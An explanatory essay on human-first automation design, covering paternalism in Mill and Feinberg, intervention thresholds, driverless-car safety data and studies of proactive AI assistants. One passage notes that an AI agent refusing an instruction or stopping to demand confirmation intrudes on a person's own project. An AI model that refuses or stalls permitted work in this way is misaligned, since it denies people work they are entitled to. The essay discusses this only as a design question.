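# Human-First AI Design: Leaving People in Control and Intervening Only When There Is Real Risk

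## What the principle says and where it comes from

Human-first design loosely describes building automated systems so that a person keeps control of an activity and the system acts only when serious harm has become likely. For example, when a driver comes up behind slow traffic, the car's sensors measure the gap and how fast it is closing. The software does not intervene while the driver can still brake comfortably. If the gap keeps shrinking and the driver does nothing, the car brakes, and the driver then carries on driving. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) counts this sort of collision avoidance among the "modest changes to existing car designs" that can make driving safer. Toyota has used the name Guardian for a more ambitious system based on a similar idea.

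The principle has three parts. The person acts by default, without asking the system for permission. The system monitors the situation by collecting data and continually estimating how likely harm is and how bad it would be. It intervenes only when the risk exceeds a threshold. Removing any one of these produces a different kind of machine. If the person doesn't drive by default, the car is self-driving. Without the monitoring, it is roughly a car from 1980. Without the threshold, it corrects every small wobble, and the driver will probably want to turn the system off.

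An intervention is an act by which a system changes, blocks or replaces what a person is doing, or brings in someone else. The intervention threshold is the level of estimated risk at which the system intervenes. Because the estimate can be wrong, a car may brake for a shadow or for a hazard the driver was already handling, which is a needless intervention, or fail to brake when the danger is real, which is a missed intervention. With the same sensors and software, lowering the threshold to reduce missed interventions generally causes more needless ones. An override is the person's power to cancel or overrule what the system does.

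Minimal intervention is the rule that a system should act as rarely, as late or as slightly as safety allows. A system can't do all three at once, because the later it acts, the more forcefully it has to act. To stop before an obstacle at distance d, a car moving at speed v needs a steady deceleration of v²/(2d). At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with 50 metres left, this is 4 metres per second squared, a firm but ordinary stop. If the software waits until 25 metres remain, the driver has longer to react, so the car will intervene less often. But the stop then takes 8 metres per second squared, which is close to what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road.

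### Who steps into whose work

"Intervention" can mean that a machine steps into something a person is doing, as when a car brakes automatically. It can also mean that a person steps into something a machine is doing, as when a trader halts a program that has begun to sell too fast. The second kind is more clearly called "human intervention". In both kinds, one party acts while the other watches and steps in when some threshold is crossed. However, people get bored with watching, unlike software, and they can answer for their decision to step in, which a braking system can't do.

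Human-first design is about machines intervening in people's activities. Most law on human oversight, meaning the ways people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it, is about people intervening in what machines do. So is much of the writing on meaningful human control, the standard that a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and that its acts must be traceable to someone who can answer for them. A rule written for one kind of intervention may be useless for the other; for example, giving a trader a stop button doesn't determine when a car should brake.

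AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor, raise both problems at once. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a shared folder has handed the work over, and most needs to be able to stop the agent before it deletes the wrong files. But an agent that refuses an instruction, or stops to demand confirmation, intervenes in the person's own project. According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026), one difference between AI systems and older software is that the system can now start an action, which once only people could do.

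### Machines that guard people

The idea that machines should guard people, rather than the reverse, goes back at least to a 1951 report on air traffic. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), written by ten psychologists and funded by the US Air Navigation Development Board, examined which jobs in a future control system should go to people and which to machines. Its answer, which became famous as Fitts's list, was that people did better than the machines of the day at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, storing information for years and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines did better at speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, deduction, and doing several operations at once.

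Some items on the list were based on measurements. In one earlier experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft; the pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls. Other items, as Fitts and colleagues admitted, were little better than informed opinion. Later engineers often treated the list as a rule for assigning each job to whichever did it better, the human or the machine. Assignments made this way become outdated as machines get better at more jobs. Fitts and colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build.

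Fitts and colleagues' advice on monitoring has aged better. Designers commonly assumed that people would watch automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down, which Fitts and colleagues thought was one of the worst arrangements for keeping anyone alert. People with nothing to do for long stretches become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who hasn't been following the traffic can't make a sound decision in the first moments of an emergency. They proposed instead that people do the active work and that equipment make it impossible for them to break basic safety rules, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They pointed out that railways had long divided the work this way, with people moving the traffic and mostly automatic devices guarding against collisions.

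The 1951 proposal already has a person who acts and a machine that watches and blocks. An engineer today might call the equipment a crude safety filter, meaning software that checks each proposed action and changes it only if it would make future harm unavoidable or too likely. The proposal differs from the current principle in two ways. Its trigger was a fixed rule rather than an estimate of risk, and its argument was about attention. Fitts and colleagues claimed that controllers were bad at monitoring, not that they had any right to run their own affairs. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, wrote in its foreword that readers might question whether people were as poor at monitoring as the report claimed, and that research should settle the point.

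### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, arrived at the same division of work through research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and they treated it as a matter of degree, with a ten-level scale of automation. In the wording that Shneiderman takes from a summary published in 2000, the computer at level 1 offers no assistance and the person makes every decision. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Sheridan remarked with some concern in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone had expected. The car industry's six levels of self-driving follow the same pattern.

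The car that brakes at the last moment fits badly on any such scale. It belongs near level 1 for almost the whole journey and near the top for a second or so, and an average of the two would be meaningless. The condition that makes it switch sets this car apart, and a scale of levels can't record that condition.

Meanwhile, industry was building the arrangement that Fitts and colleagues had advised against. By the time the National Research Council published *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), automation had been creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do" for fifteen years.

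### Control against delegation

The other half of the principle, that control belongs with the person from the start, comes more from an argument about everyday software. In 1997 Shneiderman twice debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory in public. The organisers of the CHI 97 conference (1997) billed the second debate as one between direct manipulation and intelligent software agents, with a researcher from Apple as referee.

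Shneiderman introduced the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result at once, and can undo each small step. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), which contains excerpts from the debates, describes his FilmFinder as an example. It displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots, and users narrowed them down with sliders for attributes such as length and year while the screen updated within a tenth of a second. He argued that people who can see and predict what the computer does will take responsibility for what they do with it.

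Maes replied that this suited trained users and tidy data. She argued that the web was messy and constantly changing, and that its new users could hardly program a video recorder. People with too much to do have always delegated, she said, and she herself didn't want to learn to repair her car, however good the interface. A software agent, in her sense, learns a person's habits, takes the initiative, and keeps running while the person does something else. One of her laboratory's agents sold second-hand goods. The owner of a music CD could tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and wait most of two months before lowering the price.

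Maes and Shneiderman ended up closer than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and said that users must be able to hand over tasks but "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and welcomed adaptive algorithms under a predictable interface, much as a car engine adjusts itself while the driver just presses the pedal. Some disagreement remained, because a person can feel in control of an agent without being able to predict what it will do next, and Shneiderman's case for responsibility depends on prediction. Looking back in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that the disagreement had started over control.

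The debate involved no dangerous cases, though. The worst outcome discussed was watching a dull film or selling a CD too cheaply. The debate is therefore relevant to who should act by default, but hardly at all to when a machine should override that default to prevent harm.

### High automation together with high control

Shneiderman's later work argues that designers don't have to choose between human control and automation. The ten levels assume that more automation means less human control, which *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) calls a "zero-sum situation". The paper instead plots human control and automation on separate axes, so a design can score high on both. A digital camera does, because the photographer picks the subject and the moment while the software handles focus and exposure. Piano playing has high control and low automation. Airbags and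 anti-lock brakes are highly automated and leave people little control, because no human could act in time.

Hospital pain relief shows how the chart works. A plain morphine drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated drip varies the dose by time of day and sensor readings, but the patient still can't control it. A third design lets the patient trigger a dose, then blocks another for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman prefers a version that keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning to choose suitable doses, explanations for the patient, and a control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps.

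The third pump is arguably better by the standard of minimal intervention. It intervenes only when the patient presses too soon or the total dose gets too high, whereas software shapes every dose in the preferred version. The preferred version may well relieve pain more safely, but the comparison shows that "high automation and high control" and "step in only when there is real risk" are different goals, and a designer can achieve one without the other.

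The claim that high automation and high human control go together is convincing for cameras, lifts and thermostats, where examples exist and people like them, but it is weaker as a general claim. Shneiderman argues from chosen examples and lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work, so nobody can yet check where a new system falls on his chart of the two. Readers also disagree about which designs the chart marks as faulty. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which links the chart to meaningful human control, treats the whole corner of high automation and low control as a fault, while Shneiderman places pacemakers there as legitimate designs and warns only about the far edge.

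Shneiderman also warns against too much human control, which is where his work comes closest to the human-first principle. Breathalyser locks stop drunk drivers from starting their cars, and pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. He also raises a harder case, asking whether cars should prevent drivers from going more than 20 miles per hour above the speed limit, which would save many lives but also slow down a parent racing an injured child to hospital. He leaves the question open, and the chart doesn't help to answer it because it has no axis for risk.

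### Human-centred, human-first and AI-first

"Human-centred" is the more common label, and it covers much more than control. Xu describes human-centred AI as a design philosophy under which AI should augment people and not harm or replace them, and includes dignity, fairness and the good of society in its aims. A system could meet many of those aims while constantly taking the initiative. "Human-first" suggests something narrower, that the person acts before the system does, but writers use both terms loosely, and a reader can't tell from either one what a given system does.

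By contrast, *Reversing the Paradigm* (Spera and Agrawal, 2025) defines "AI-first" systems as those in which AI agents perform the tasks and make the decisions while people supervise, set strategy and intervene selectively. It also calls for "well-calibrated intervention thresholds", like the one in the braking car, except that the person intervenes instead of the machine. Spera and Agrawal argue that human decisions become a bottleneck as AI improves, because work waits for approval and people supervising several agents at once become overloaded. The problem is real, but their remedy returns people to the monitoring role that Fitts and colleagues distrusted. It also adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

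Spera and Agrawal's main example also fits the definition poorly. Both work for Minerva CQ, whose software prompts call-centre staff during live calls, and the staff can override its suggestions. Spera and Agrawal themselves say that people remain in the loop there today. The gains they report from its customers, such as calls 20 to 40 per cent shorter, therefore come from people working with a machine's help, the arrangement they propose to reverse.

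## Why control stays with the person, and which harms justify stepping in

Fitts and colleagues wanted air traffic controllers to do the active work because people are poor at watching machines. That reason applies only while somebody has to watch. If a machine could do the whole job better than any person, leaving the person in charge would need another justification. *Paternalism* (1998), an encyclopedia entry by Richard Arneson, sums up a simple argument against leaving people in charge, which is that nothing counts against stopping someone's self-inflicted harm when it is possible to stop it. Paternalism here means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good.

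### Four reasons to leave people in charge

Philosophers' most developed reply is that the choice belongs to the person, however it turns out. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who wrote four volumes on the limits of the criminal law, argued that the life a rash person endangers "belongs to him and to no one else". Arneson quotes this in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* and denies that such a right can be absolute. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates how to live both overrule people for their own good, but the seat belt law takes very little from them. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right when the good at stake is enormous and the loss of self-determination slight. That seems correct for a car that takes over the brakes for one second. His argument still leaves respect for choice as a strong default that should be set aside only for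 a good reason. But the right covers only what people do to themselves, and most bad driving endangers someone else.

A second argument, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong in general or wrong for the particular case. Braking software relies on such presumptions too, because engineers wrote it before the journey began. Its radar measures the gap ahead better than the driver's eyes do, but it can't detect that the driver is Shneiderman's parent with an injured child in the back. So the argument supports giving people authority over their aims, but not over stopping distances. It has also probably weakened since 1859, because Mill had in mind neighbours and officials, who lacked the ten years of messages, purchases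 and sleep records that software can now draw on. Predicting what someone usually chooses still isn't the same as knowing why today is an exception, but these records narrow the gap between what outsiders know and what the person knows.

Responsibility is a third reason. For *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (2017), Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute interviewed researchers about a principle that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. The philosopher Patrick Lin told her that without human control "it could be unclear who's responsible", though he didn't think every activity needed it. The psychologist Joshua Greene took the principle to mean that a person either makes each decision or specifically hands it to the machine. That requires less than leaving the person in control. Someone who hires a driverless taxi has handed over the driving, and the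 company can answer for a crash. The responsibility argument only supports having someone clearly answerable, and shared control makes that harder. If a car brakes for a shadow and a van hits it from behind, the driver, the carmaker and the van driver can all blame each other.

The last argument is that people keep a skill by using it. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, wrote that people whom the law forces to behave well can hardly develop critical judgment, and he listed the "stunting of rational powers" among the bad effects of coercion. He was discussing laws on private morality, but the reasoning extends to flying or reading a map. It applies only to skills that someone will need again, so it gives little reason to preserve the skill of starting an engine with a crank. Drills and simulators can also maintain a skill without leaving people in charge of the real work. The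 argument is much stronger against constant help, such as steering that corrects the car's position in its lane all day, than against a system that brakes once a year and otherwise leaves the driver to practise.

The case for leaving control with the person is stronger when the consequences of a choice fall on them, because people know their own aims and their choices deserve respect. When the consequences fall on others, the remaining reasons are mostly to keep people responsible and skilled, and designers can sometimes do that in other ways.

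### Mill's bridge

Mill's harm principle is that society may use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, Mill wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant". Even harm to others doesn't always justify interference. The winner of a competitive examination leaves the losers worse off, but nobody should prevent that. A definite risk of harm can also justify interference. Mill thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though no one should be punished simply for being drunk.

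The final chapter of *On Liberty* describes an apparent exception to the rule. If a man starts across a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back. Mill saw no real infringement of liberty in this, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

But if the bridge might hold, Mill argued, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, and others may warn him but not hold him back. Mill made exceptions for a child, someone delirious, and someone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

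Sensors never provide the certainty Mill requires, because every automatic system works from an estimate. On a strict reading, such a system could only warn an adult who risked nothing but their own life. But Mill's exception for absorption would allow a car to brake for a driver who is reading a text message while the traffic ahead stops, just as it would allow a bystander to step in. The people in front are at risk too, which would justify braking even if the driver were paying attention. Neither justification would apply to software that kept an alert adult from riding a motorcycle without a helmet.

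Mill also thought the power to prevent harm was far easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom can fairly be described as making some offence easier. That is a reason to worry about systems that monitor people continuously, even if they rarely intervene.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Stopping the man on the bridge is easy to justify because he doesn't know about the danger. Feinberg drew a general distinction from this between soft paternalism, which allows interference only when a choice is uninformed or involuntary, and hard paternalism, which allows it even when the choice is informed and voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates this with a walker who speaks only Japanese, so the bystander can't explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the bridge. If he does know and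 wants to cross anyway, even in order to die, the soft paternalist has to let him go, while a hard paternalist may keep holding him. Feinberg's own rule, which Arneson quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), let the state stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct was substantially nonvoluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it was.

Arneson explains that for Feinberg, a choice need only be "voluntary enough" to be protected from interference, and that this standard rises as the possible harm gets larger and harder to reverse. Coercion, factual mistakes, strong emotion, bad reasoning and haste all make a choice less voluntary. Software follows the same rule when it deletes one file at a click but requires the user to type "erase" before it wipes a disk.

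The sliding standard has problems. Arneson points out that some people's settled values include a liking for impulsive decisions. A system that treated haste as a sign of impaired choice would overrule these people in the name of what they "really" wanted. The standard can also rise too high. If a designer demands enough reflection before a deadly risk, no actual rock climber will pass, and soft paternalism will forbid climbing just as hard paternalism might. Feinberg's theory gives no formula for how high the standard should go. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) calls his critique the most thorough by any liberal philosopher, but describes being once convinced by it and "now less sure".

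An intervention doesn't become soft paternalism because the person is grateful for it afterwards. Arneson gives the example of young people who choose to smoke although they know that older smokers tend to regret having started. Their choice is voluntary, so a soft paternalist has no ground for stopping them. A company that defends a block by saying that most users later approved of it is therefore giving a hard paternalist's defence. But Feinberg thought people could bind their future selves by agreeing beforehand, so a driver who switches on a speed limiter in the morning has authorised it to limit her speed in the afternoon, even if she then wants to go faster.

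### Six tests for an intervention

These arguments yield six tests for stepping in. The first is the severity of the harm, because a small loss of control can be worth accepting to avoid a very large loss of something else. The second is its probability, because Mill allowed force against certain disaster but only a warning against possible disaster. The third is its imminence, which comes from Mill's condition that there be no time to warn and from the "clear and present danger" test for restricting speech, which Feinberg treats as a corollary of the harm principle. Imminence matters because the loss from interfering is certain and immediate, while a distant harm may never happen or the person may avoid it unaided. The fourth test, from the harm principle, is who bears the harm. The fifth, from the distinction between soft and hard paternalism, is the person's capacity and consent. The sixth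 is whether a milder step would be enough, as a shout would be on the bridge if there were time.

Two cases show how the tests work together. In one, a pilot carrying three passengers has passed out from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft is descending towards a mountain. In the other, a healthy sailor, alone in her own boat, is steering towards a storm. She has read the forecast, and her autopilot could turn the boat around. Suppose her chance of drowning is one in fifty.

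| Test | Unconscious pilot | Alert sailor |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death of four people, perhaps more on the ground | Her own death |
| Probability | Near certain if nothing changes the flight path | One in fifty |
| Imminence | Less than a minute | Several hours |
| Who bears the harm | The pilot and other people | Only the sailor |
| Capacity and consent | Unable to choose, and would surely want rescue | Able to choose, informed, and has decided to go |
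| Milder step | An alarm has already failed to wake him | Show her the forecast and ask her to confirm |

The two cases differ little in severity, since the sailor may also die. A system that ranked dangers by severity alone might wrongly turn her boat around. Under all five of the other tests, the system should take control of the aircraft and leave the boat alone. Even Feinberg could accept rescuing the pilot, because nobody is making a choice that the machine would overrule. The answer would be the same if he were flying alone over empty country.

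If the sailor drowns, her family will grieve, and a lifeboat crew may risk their lives looking for her. Mill answered the first point by separating an injury to a definite person, or the breach of a definite duty, from the "constructive" injury that someone does to society by looking after themselves badly. Leaving young children without support would count as harm to others, but her friends' distress would not be enough. The risk to the lifeboat crew is harder to dismiss because it is real and falls on particular people, although they volunteered for it. Her condition may also change. If cold makes her confused and she stops answering the radio, she can no longer choose, the danger is closer and more likely, and warnings have stopped working. An autopilot that was right to leave her alone earlier might then be right to turn back.

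Who bears the harm also affects how the other tests apply. When the danger is to others, the consent of the person causing it no longer decides whether to step in, and a lower probability of harm can justify doing so. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers accept a right against being put at risk as well as a right against being harmed, but that attempts to define it run into notorious puzzles. An obvious one is that all driving puts other people at some risk, so the right can't rule out every risk. How much risk is too much depends partly on the harm done by needless interventions and by missed ones.

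### Harms that build up slowly

A system that steps in only when harm is imminent will miss harms that build up gradually. No single trip with a navigation app endangers its user's sense of direction, but after years of daily use she may be unable to cross her own city when her phone dies. Dependence on a chatbot for company can develop the same way, as can manipulation by a feed that learns which posts keep someone scrolling. In these cases, the system that might step in is often the one causing the harm.

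One reply is that slow harms need rules set in advance. Mill's treatment of poisons in *On Liberty* is an early model. He would require a label warning that the drug is dangerous, and perhaps a register of each buyer's name and address, the quantity sold and the stated purpose. The shopkeeper doesn't have to judge each customer, and the poison stays on sale. Mill also thought that special restrictions on the drink trade were justified because it profited from drunkenness. Modern equivalents might include scheduled manual flying for airline pilots, or a duty on companies to disclose that they have tuned an app to keep people using it longer. Such rules work well for trained professions, because an employer can schedule practice without knowing when anyone will need the skill.

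Warning labels work less well when the harm is unknown. Victorian chemists knew what arsenic did, but nobody yet knows what twenty years of confiding in a chatbot does, and the evidence will come from people who have already done it. Disclosure may also fail to protect anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default option had just as much effect after researchers explained their reasons for choosing it. This suggests that it is possible to influence people honestly, but also that a label may not cancel the influence.

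Making a rule early also doesn't change what justifies it. An adult who uses a companion app knowing that it may leave him lonelier is like the young smoker. Forbidding him to use it would be hard paternalism, whether a legislature did so years ahead or the app locked itself at midnight. Mill would probably have let him continue and accepted the diffuse harm to society. Mill would have less reason to accept a whole profession losing a skill, because its patients or passengers would be harmed.

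### No default is neutral

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocates of "nudging", point out that an employer has to choose between enrolling staff in a pension unless they opt out and leaving them out unless they opt in. Either choice steers people, because most of them stick with what they are given. Leaving control with the person is also a default of this kind, so a designer can't defend it as the absence of influence. A carmaker in effect decides for most of its drivers whether it ships cars with emergency braking switched on or off.

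This is correct, but not all influence is alike. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as something that forbids no option and does not significantly change incentives. A car that brakes against the driver's wishes takes away an option, if only for a second. Their point matters most for settings that someone chooses long before any danger, such as the system's sensitivity and the number of menus a driver must open to turn it off. Sunstein requires that officials disclose such choices and submit them to public scrutiny. But public approval is an unreliable guide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments published in 2015 found that people on the left and right mostly supported a nudge when it was illustrated with an example that fitted their own politics and opposed it when the example fitted the other side's.

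### When the machine drives better

The most serious challenge to human-first design is that it may kill people. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues that the public holds machines to a standard it would never apply to human drivers, and that the resulting delay in adopting driverless cars leads to deaths. He points out that about 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day and that nearly every driver claims to be better than average. People therefore compare a driverless car with the driver they imagine themselves to be.

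His evidence comes mainly from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In September 2026 Waymo (2026) reported on the more than 270 million driverless miles its cars had covered by the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. They were in 841 fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent, regardless of who was at fault. That implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and roughly 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's cars also had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The company also reported an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes in its June update, which covered 220 million miles, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one good quarter.

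These are the company's own figures, but an outside assessment reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile and 68 per cent fewer crashes overall, counting all those that a person would normally report to the police.

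For the second comparison, the researchers had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported, because companies had to report even trivial scrapes while drivers fail to report around half of all crashes. They counted incidents in which an airbag deployed, but not those in which a passenger complained of pain and then left the scene. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, too few to draw firm conclusions about individual cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, a difference that Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests may come from inconsistent standards for what is reportable. In Austin, where the sample was smallest, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher.

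Both sets of figures cover a narrow kind of driving. Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and they did no driverless freeway driving during the IIHS study (Auto Service World). No other company publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate for the rest of the industry. IIHS president David Harkey said the cars were safer "on a limited scale". Within those limits, there is strong evidence that they injure fewer people than human drivers do.

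This doesn't mean that people should stop driving. A Waymo passenger has chosen to hand over the driving and still picks the destination, so offering the ride respects people's choice, though requiring everyone to take it would not. The figures also don't support partly automated cars, which drive themselves while a person supervises. IIHS warns that supervising such a car can cause the inattention that Fitts and colleagues described.

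The main problem for the human-first position is the risk to pedestrians. A person on a crossing hasn't agreed to take a risk so that a stranger can enjoy driving, and Mill's principle doesn't protect the driver's choice once it endangers someone else. The best defence of human driving is the sixth test, whether a milder step would be enough. The human benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, many of them in older cars. Good automatic braking and breathalyser locks might remove much of the difference in injury rates between human drivers and driverless cars while leaving people at the wheel. But the Waymo and IIHS figures compare driverless cars with human drivers in general, when the relevant comparison is with drivers whose cars have these safeguards. If those drivers still injured several times as many people per mile as driverless cars, defenders of human driving in cities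 would have to explain why pedestrians should bear the extra risk.

Crash figures also leave out some of the harm to a city when machines fail. In December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a third of the city. According to Slotkin, Waymo's cars treated dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff to confirm before proceeding. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing while human drivers steered around them. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night, and nobody was hurt. Slotkin considers this a success that the news reported as a failure. He is right about safety, but the blocked streets were a real disruption that injury counts don't include.

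The challenge is strongest in driving because almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and analysts can measure crashes per mile for both people and machines. There is no such agreement about what makes a career or diet good. To choose these better than the person could, a machine would first need accurate information about what that person wants from life, and Mill's argument from knowledge still mostly holds on that question.

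## Setting the threshold when the risk is uncertain

Severity and probability are two of the tests for stepping in, but designers must combine them into a rule that a machine can follow. A one per cent chance of killing a cyclist may justify braking hard, but the same chance of scratching a wheel doesn't. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a simple way to set the threshold.

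Let p be the probability that harm will follow if the system does nothing. This has to allow for what the person is likely to do, since a hazard that the driver is about to deal with calls for no intervention. Let L be the loss that a needed intervention averts, and let C be the cost of a needless one, such as a jolt, a fright, or a van running into the back of the car. Acting averts L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it beats doing nothing when

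pL > (1 − p)C.

Rearranging this gives the intervention threshold, p* = C/(C + L). If L equals C, the system should wait until harm is more likely than not. If L is nine times C, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if L is a thousand times C, it falls to about 0.1 per cent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to C, so a designer doesn't need to put a price on a life, but does need to say how many needless interventions are worth accepting to prevent one crash. At a threshold of 0.1 per cent, about a thousand borderline interventions are needless for each one that prevents harm. Users may well conclude that the system is broken, even though it is following the formula correctly.

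### Asking before acting

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), derived the same kind of threshold for office software and added a third option, asking the person. He was responding to the argument between Shneiderman and Maes, and wanted to combine automated help with direct control. His test system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's Outlook email program. When someone opened a message, LookOut used a classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate from the text how likely the reader was to want the calendar. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. In the middle range it asked first, and at low probabilities it did nothing unless the reader clicked its icon.

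This example, with invented numbers, shows where the two thresholds come from. Suppose that opening the calendar scores +10 for a reader who wants it and −10 for one who doesn't. If the system can't ask questions, it should open the calendar only when the probability that the reader wants it is above 50 per cent. Now suppose that asking first reduces the benefit to 8, and that a needless question scores −2. Asking is better than doing nothing above 2/(2 + 8), or 20 per cent. Compared with asking, acting immediately gains 2 points if the reader wants the calendar and loses 8 if not, so it is the best choice only above 8/(8 + 2), or 80 per cent.

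The thresholds rise when interruptions are more disruptive. If the reader is concentrating on something else, a needless question might count as a loss of 8 and a needless window as a loss of 20. LookOut should then ask only above 50 per cent and act only above about 86 per cent. Horvitz noted that being in a hurry lowers the thresholds, because a rushed reader loses more when help fails to arrive. A larger screen also lowers the threshold, since an unwanted window covers less of what the reader is doing.

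In an emergency, there is no middle range where the system should ask. If the driver needs a second to answer and the crash is a second away, asking can't prevent it, so the system can only brake or wait. LookOut also estimated whether someone wanted help, which is different from whether they were in danger. It let users set the utilities or thresholds themselves, which was reasonable because the person who set them was also the one affected by an unwanted window or a missed appointment.

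### Choosing the moment

The formula compares acting now with not acting at all, but an assistant can often act later. Horvitz found that people spent longer reading long messages before they were ready for help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when a message was long.

Language models are still poor at judging when to wait. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), groups of two to four people held typed conversations about research or plans for a trip. The participants then wrote 384 factual messages that an assistant could usefully have sent, and marked the ideal point for each message and the range of points they would have accepted. Fifteen models were then shown the conversations one turn at a time. For 19 per cent of the messages, they chose a point that at least one participant considered ideal, compared with 58 per cent when they could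 see the whole transcript. When they saw one turn at a time, 46 per cent of their choices came before anyone's acceptable range had begun, and only 1 per cent came after every range had ended. The models' written reasoning nearly always gave the message's relevance as the reason to speak, and almost never considered waiting.

People who hadn't taken part in the conversations did only a little better under the same conditions. They intervened at an ideal point 24 per cent of the time and too early 40 per cent of the time. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from not knowing what will happen next. There was often no single right answer either, since all the participants agreed on the ideal point for only 30 per cent of the messages.

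The right moment to intervene is easier to find in work that has natural breaks. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 professional developers who spent five working days using a commercial code editor with an assistant that volunteered suggestions. They engaged with 52 per cent of the suggestions that appeared just after they had committed a finished piece of code, but dismissed 62 per cent of those that appeared just after they had rejected an edit by the AI. These rates measure when developers were willing to look at suggestions, not whether the suggestions helped them, and only 27 per cent of the developers called the suggestions reliable. The study was also small, and the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8 over the five days.

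*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) also found that breaks between programming tasks were the best time to step in. Its assistant took the initiative 398 times and disrupted the programmer in 12 per cent of cases, often because it treated a new comment or a selected piece of code as a sign that the programmer wanted help. An earlier experiment described in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) found that programmers preferred an assistant that chose when to speak only if its interjections were few and well spaced. But users of *Pro²Assist* (2026), which guides people through step-by-step tasks, tolerated several needless interruptions because most were reminders that came early.

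None of these mistakes put anyone in danger. A coding assistant can hold its suggestion until the developer finishes a function, but a car that delays braking to avoid interrupting the driver may not stop in time.

### Rare dangers and switched-off systems

When danger is rare, even an accurate system is usually wrong when it intervenes. Suppose one situation in 100,000 is dangerous and L is a thousand times C. A sensitive system catches 99 per cent of dangers and intervenes needlessly in 0.1 per cent of safe situations, while a strict one catches 80 per cent and intervenes needlessly in 0.001 per cent of safe situations.

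| Per 100,000 situations | Sensitive system | Strict system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught, on average | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Needless interventions | About 100 | About 1 |
| Chance that the danger is real when the system acts | About 1% | About 44% |
| Net gain if everyone keeps it on | 890C | 799C |
| Net gain if 20% of users switch off the sensitive system only | 712C | 799C |

The sensitive system makes about 101 needless interventions for each needed one. It is still the better choice under the formula, because the chance of real danger when it intervenes is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the 0.1 per cent threshold. But its advantage over the strict system is 91C, only about a tenth of its total gain. The strict system therefore does more good if more than about 10 per cent of users switch off the sensitive one and nobody switches off the strict one.

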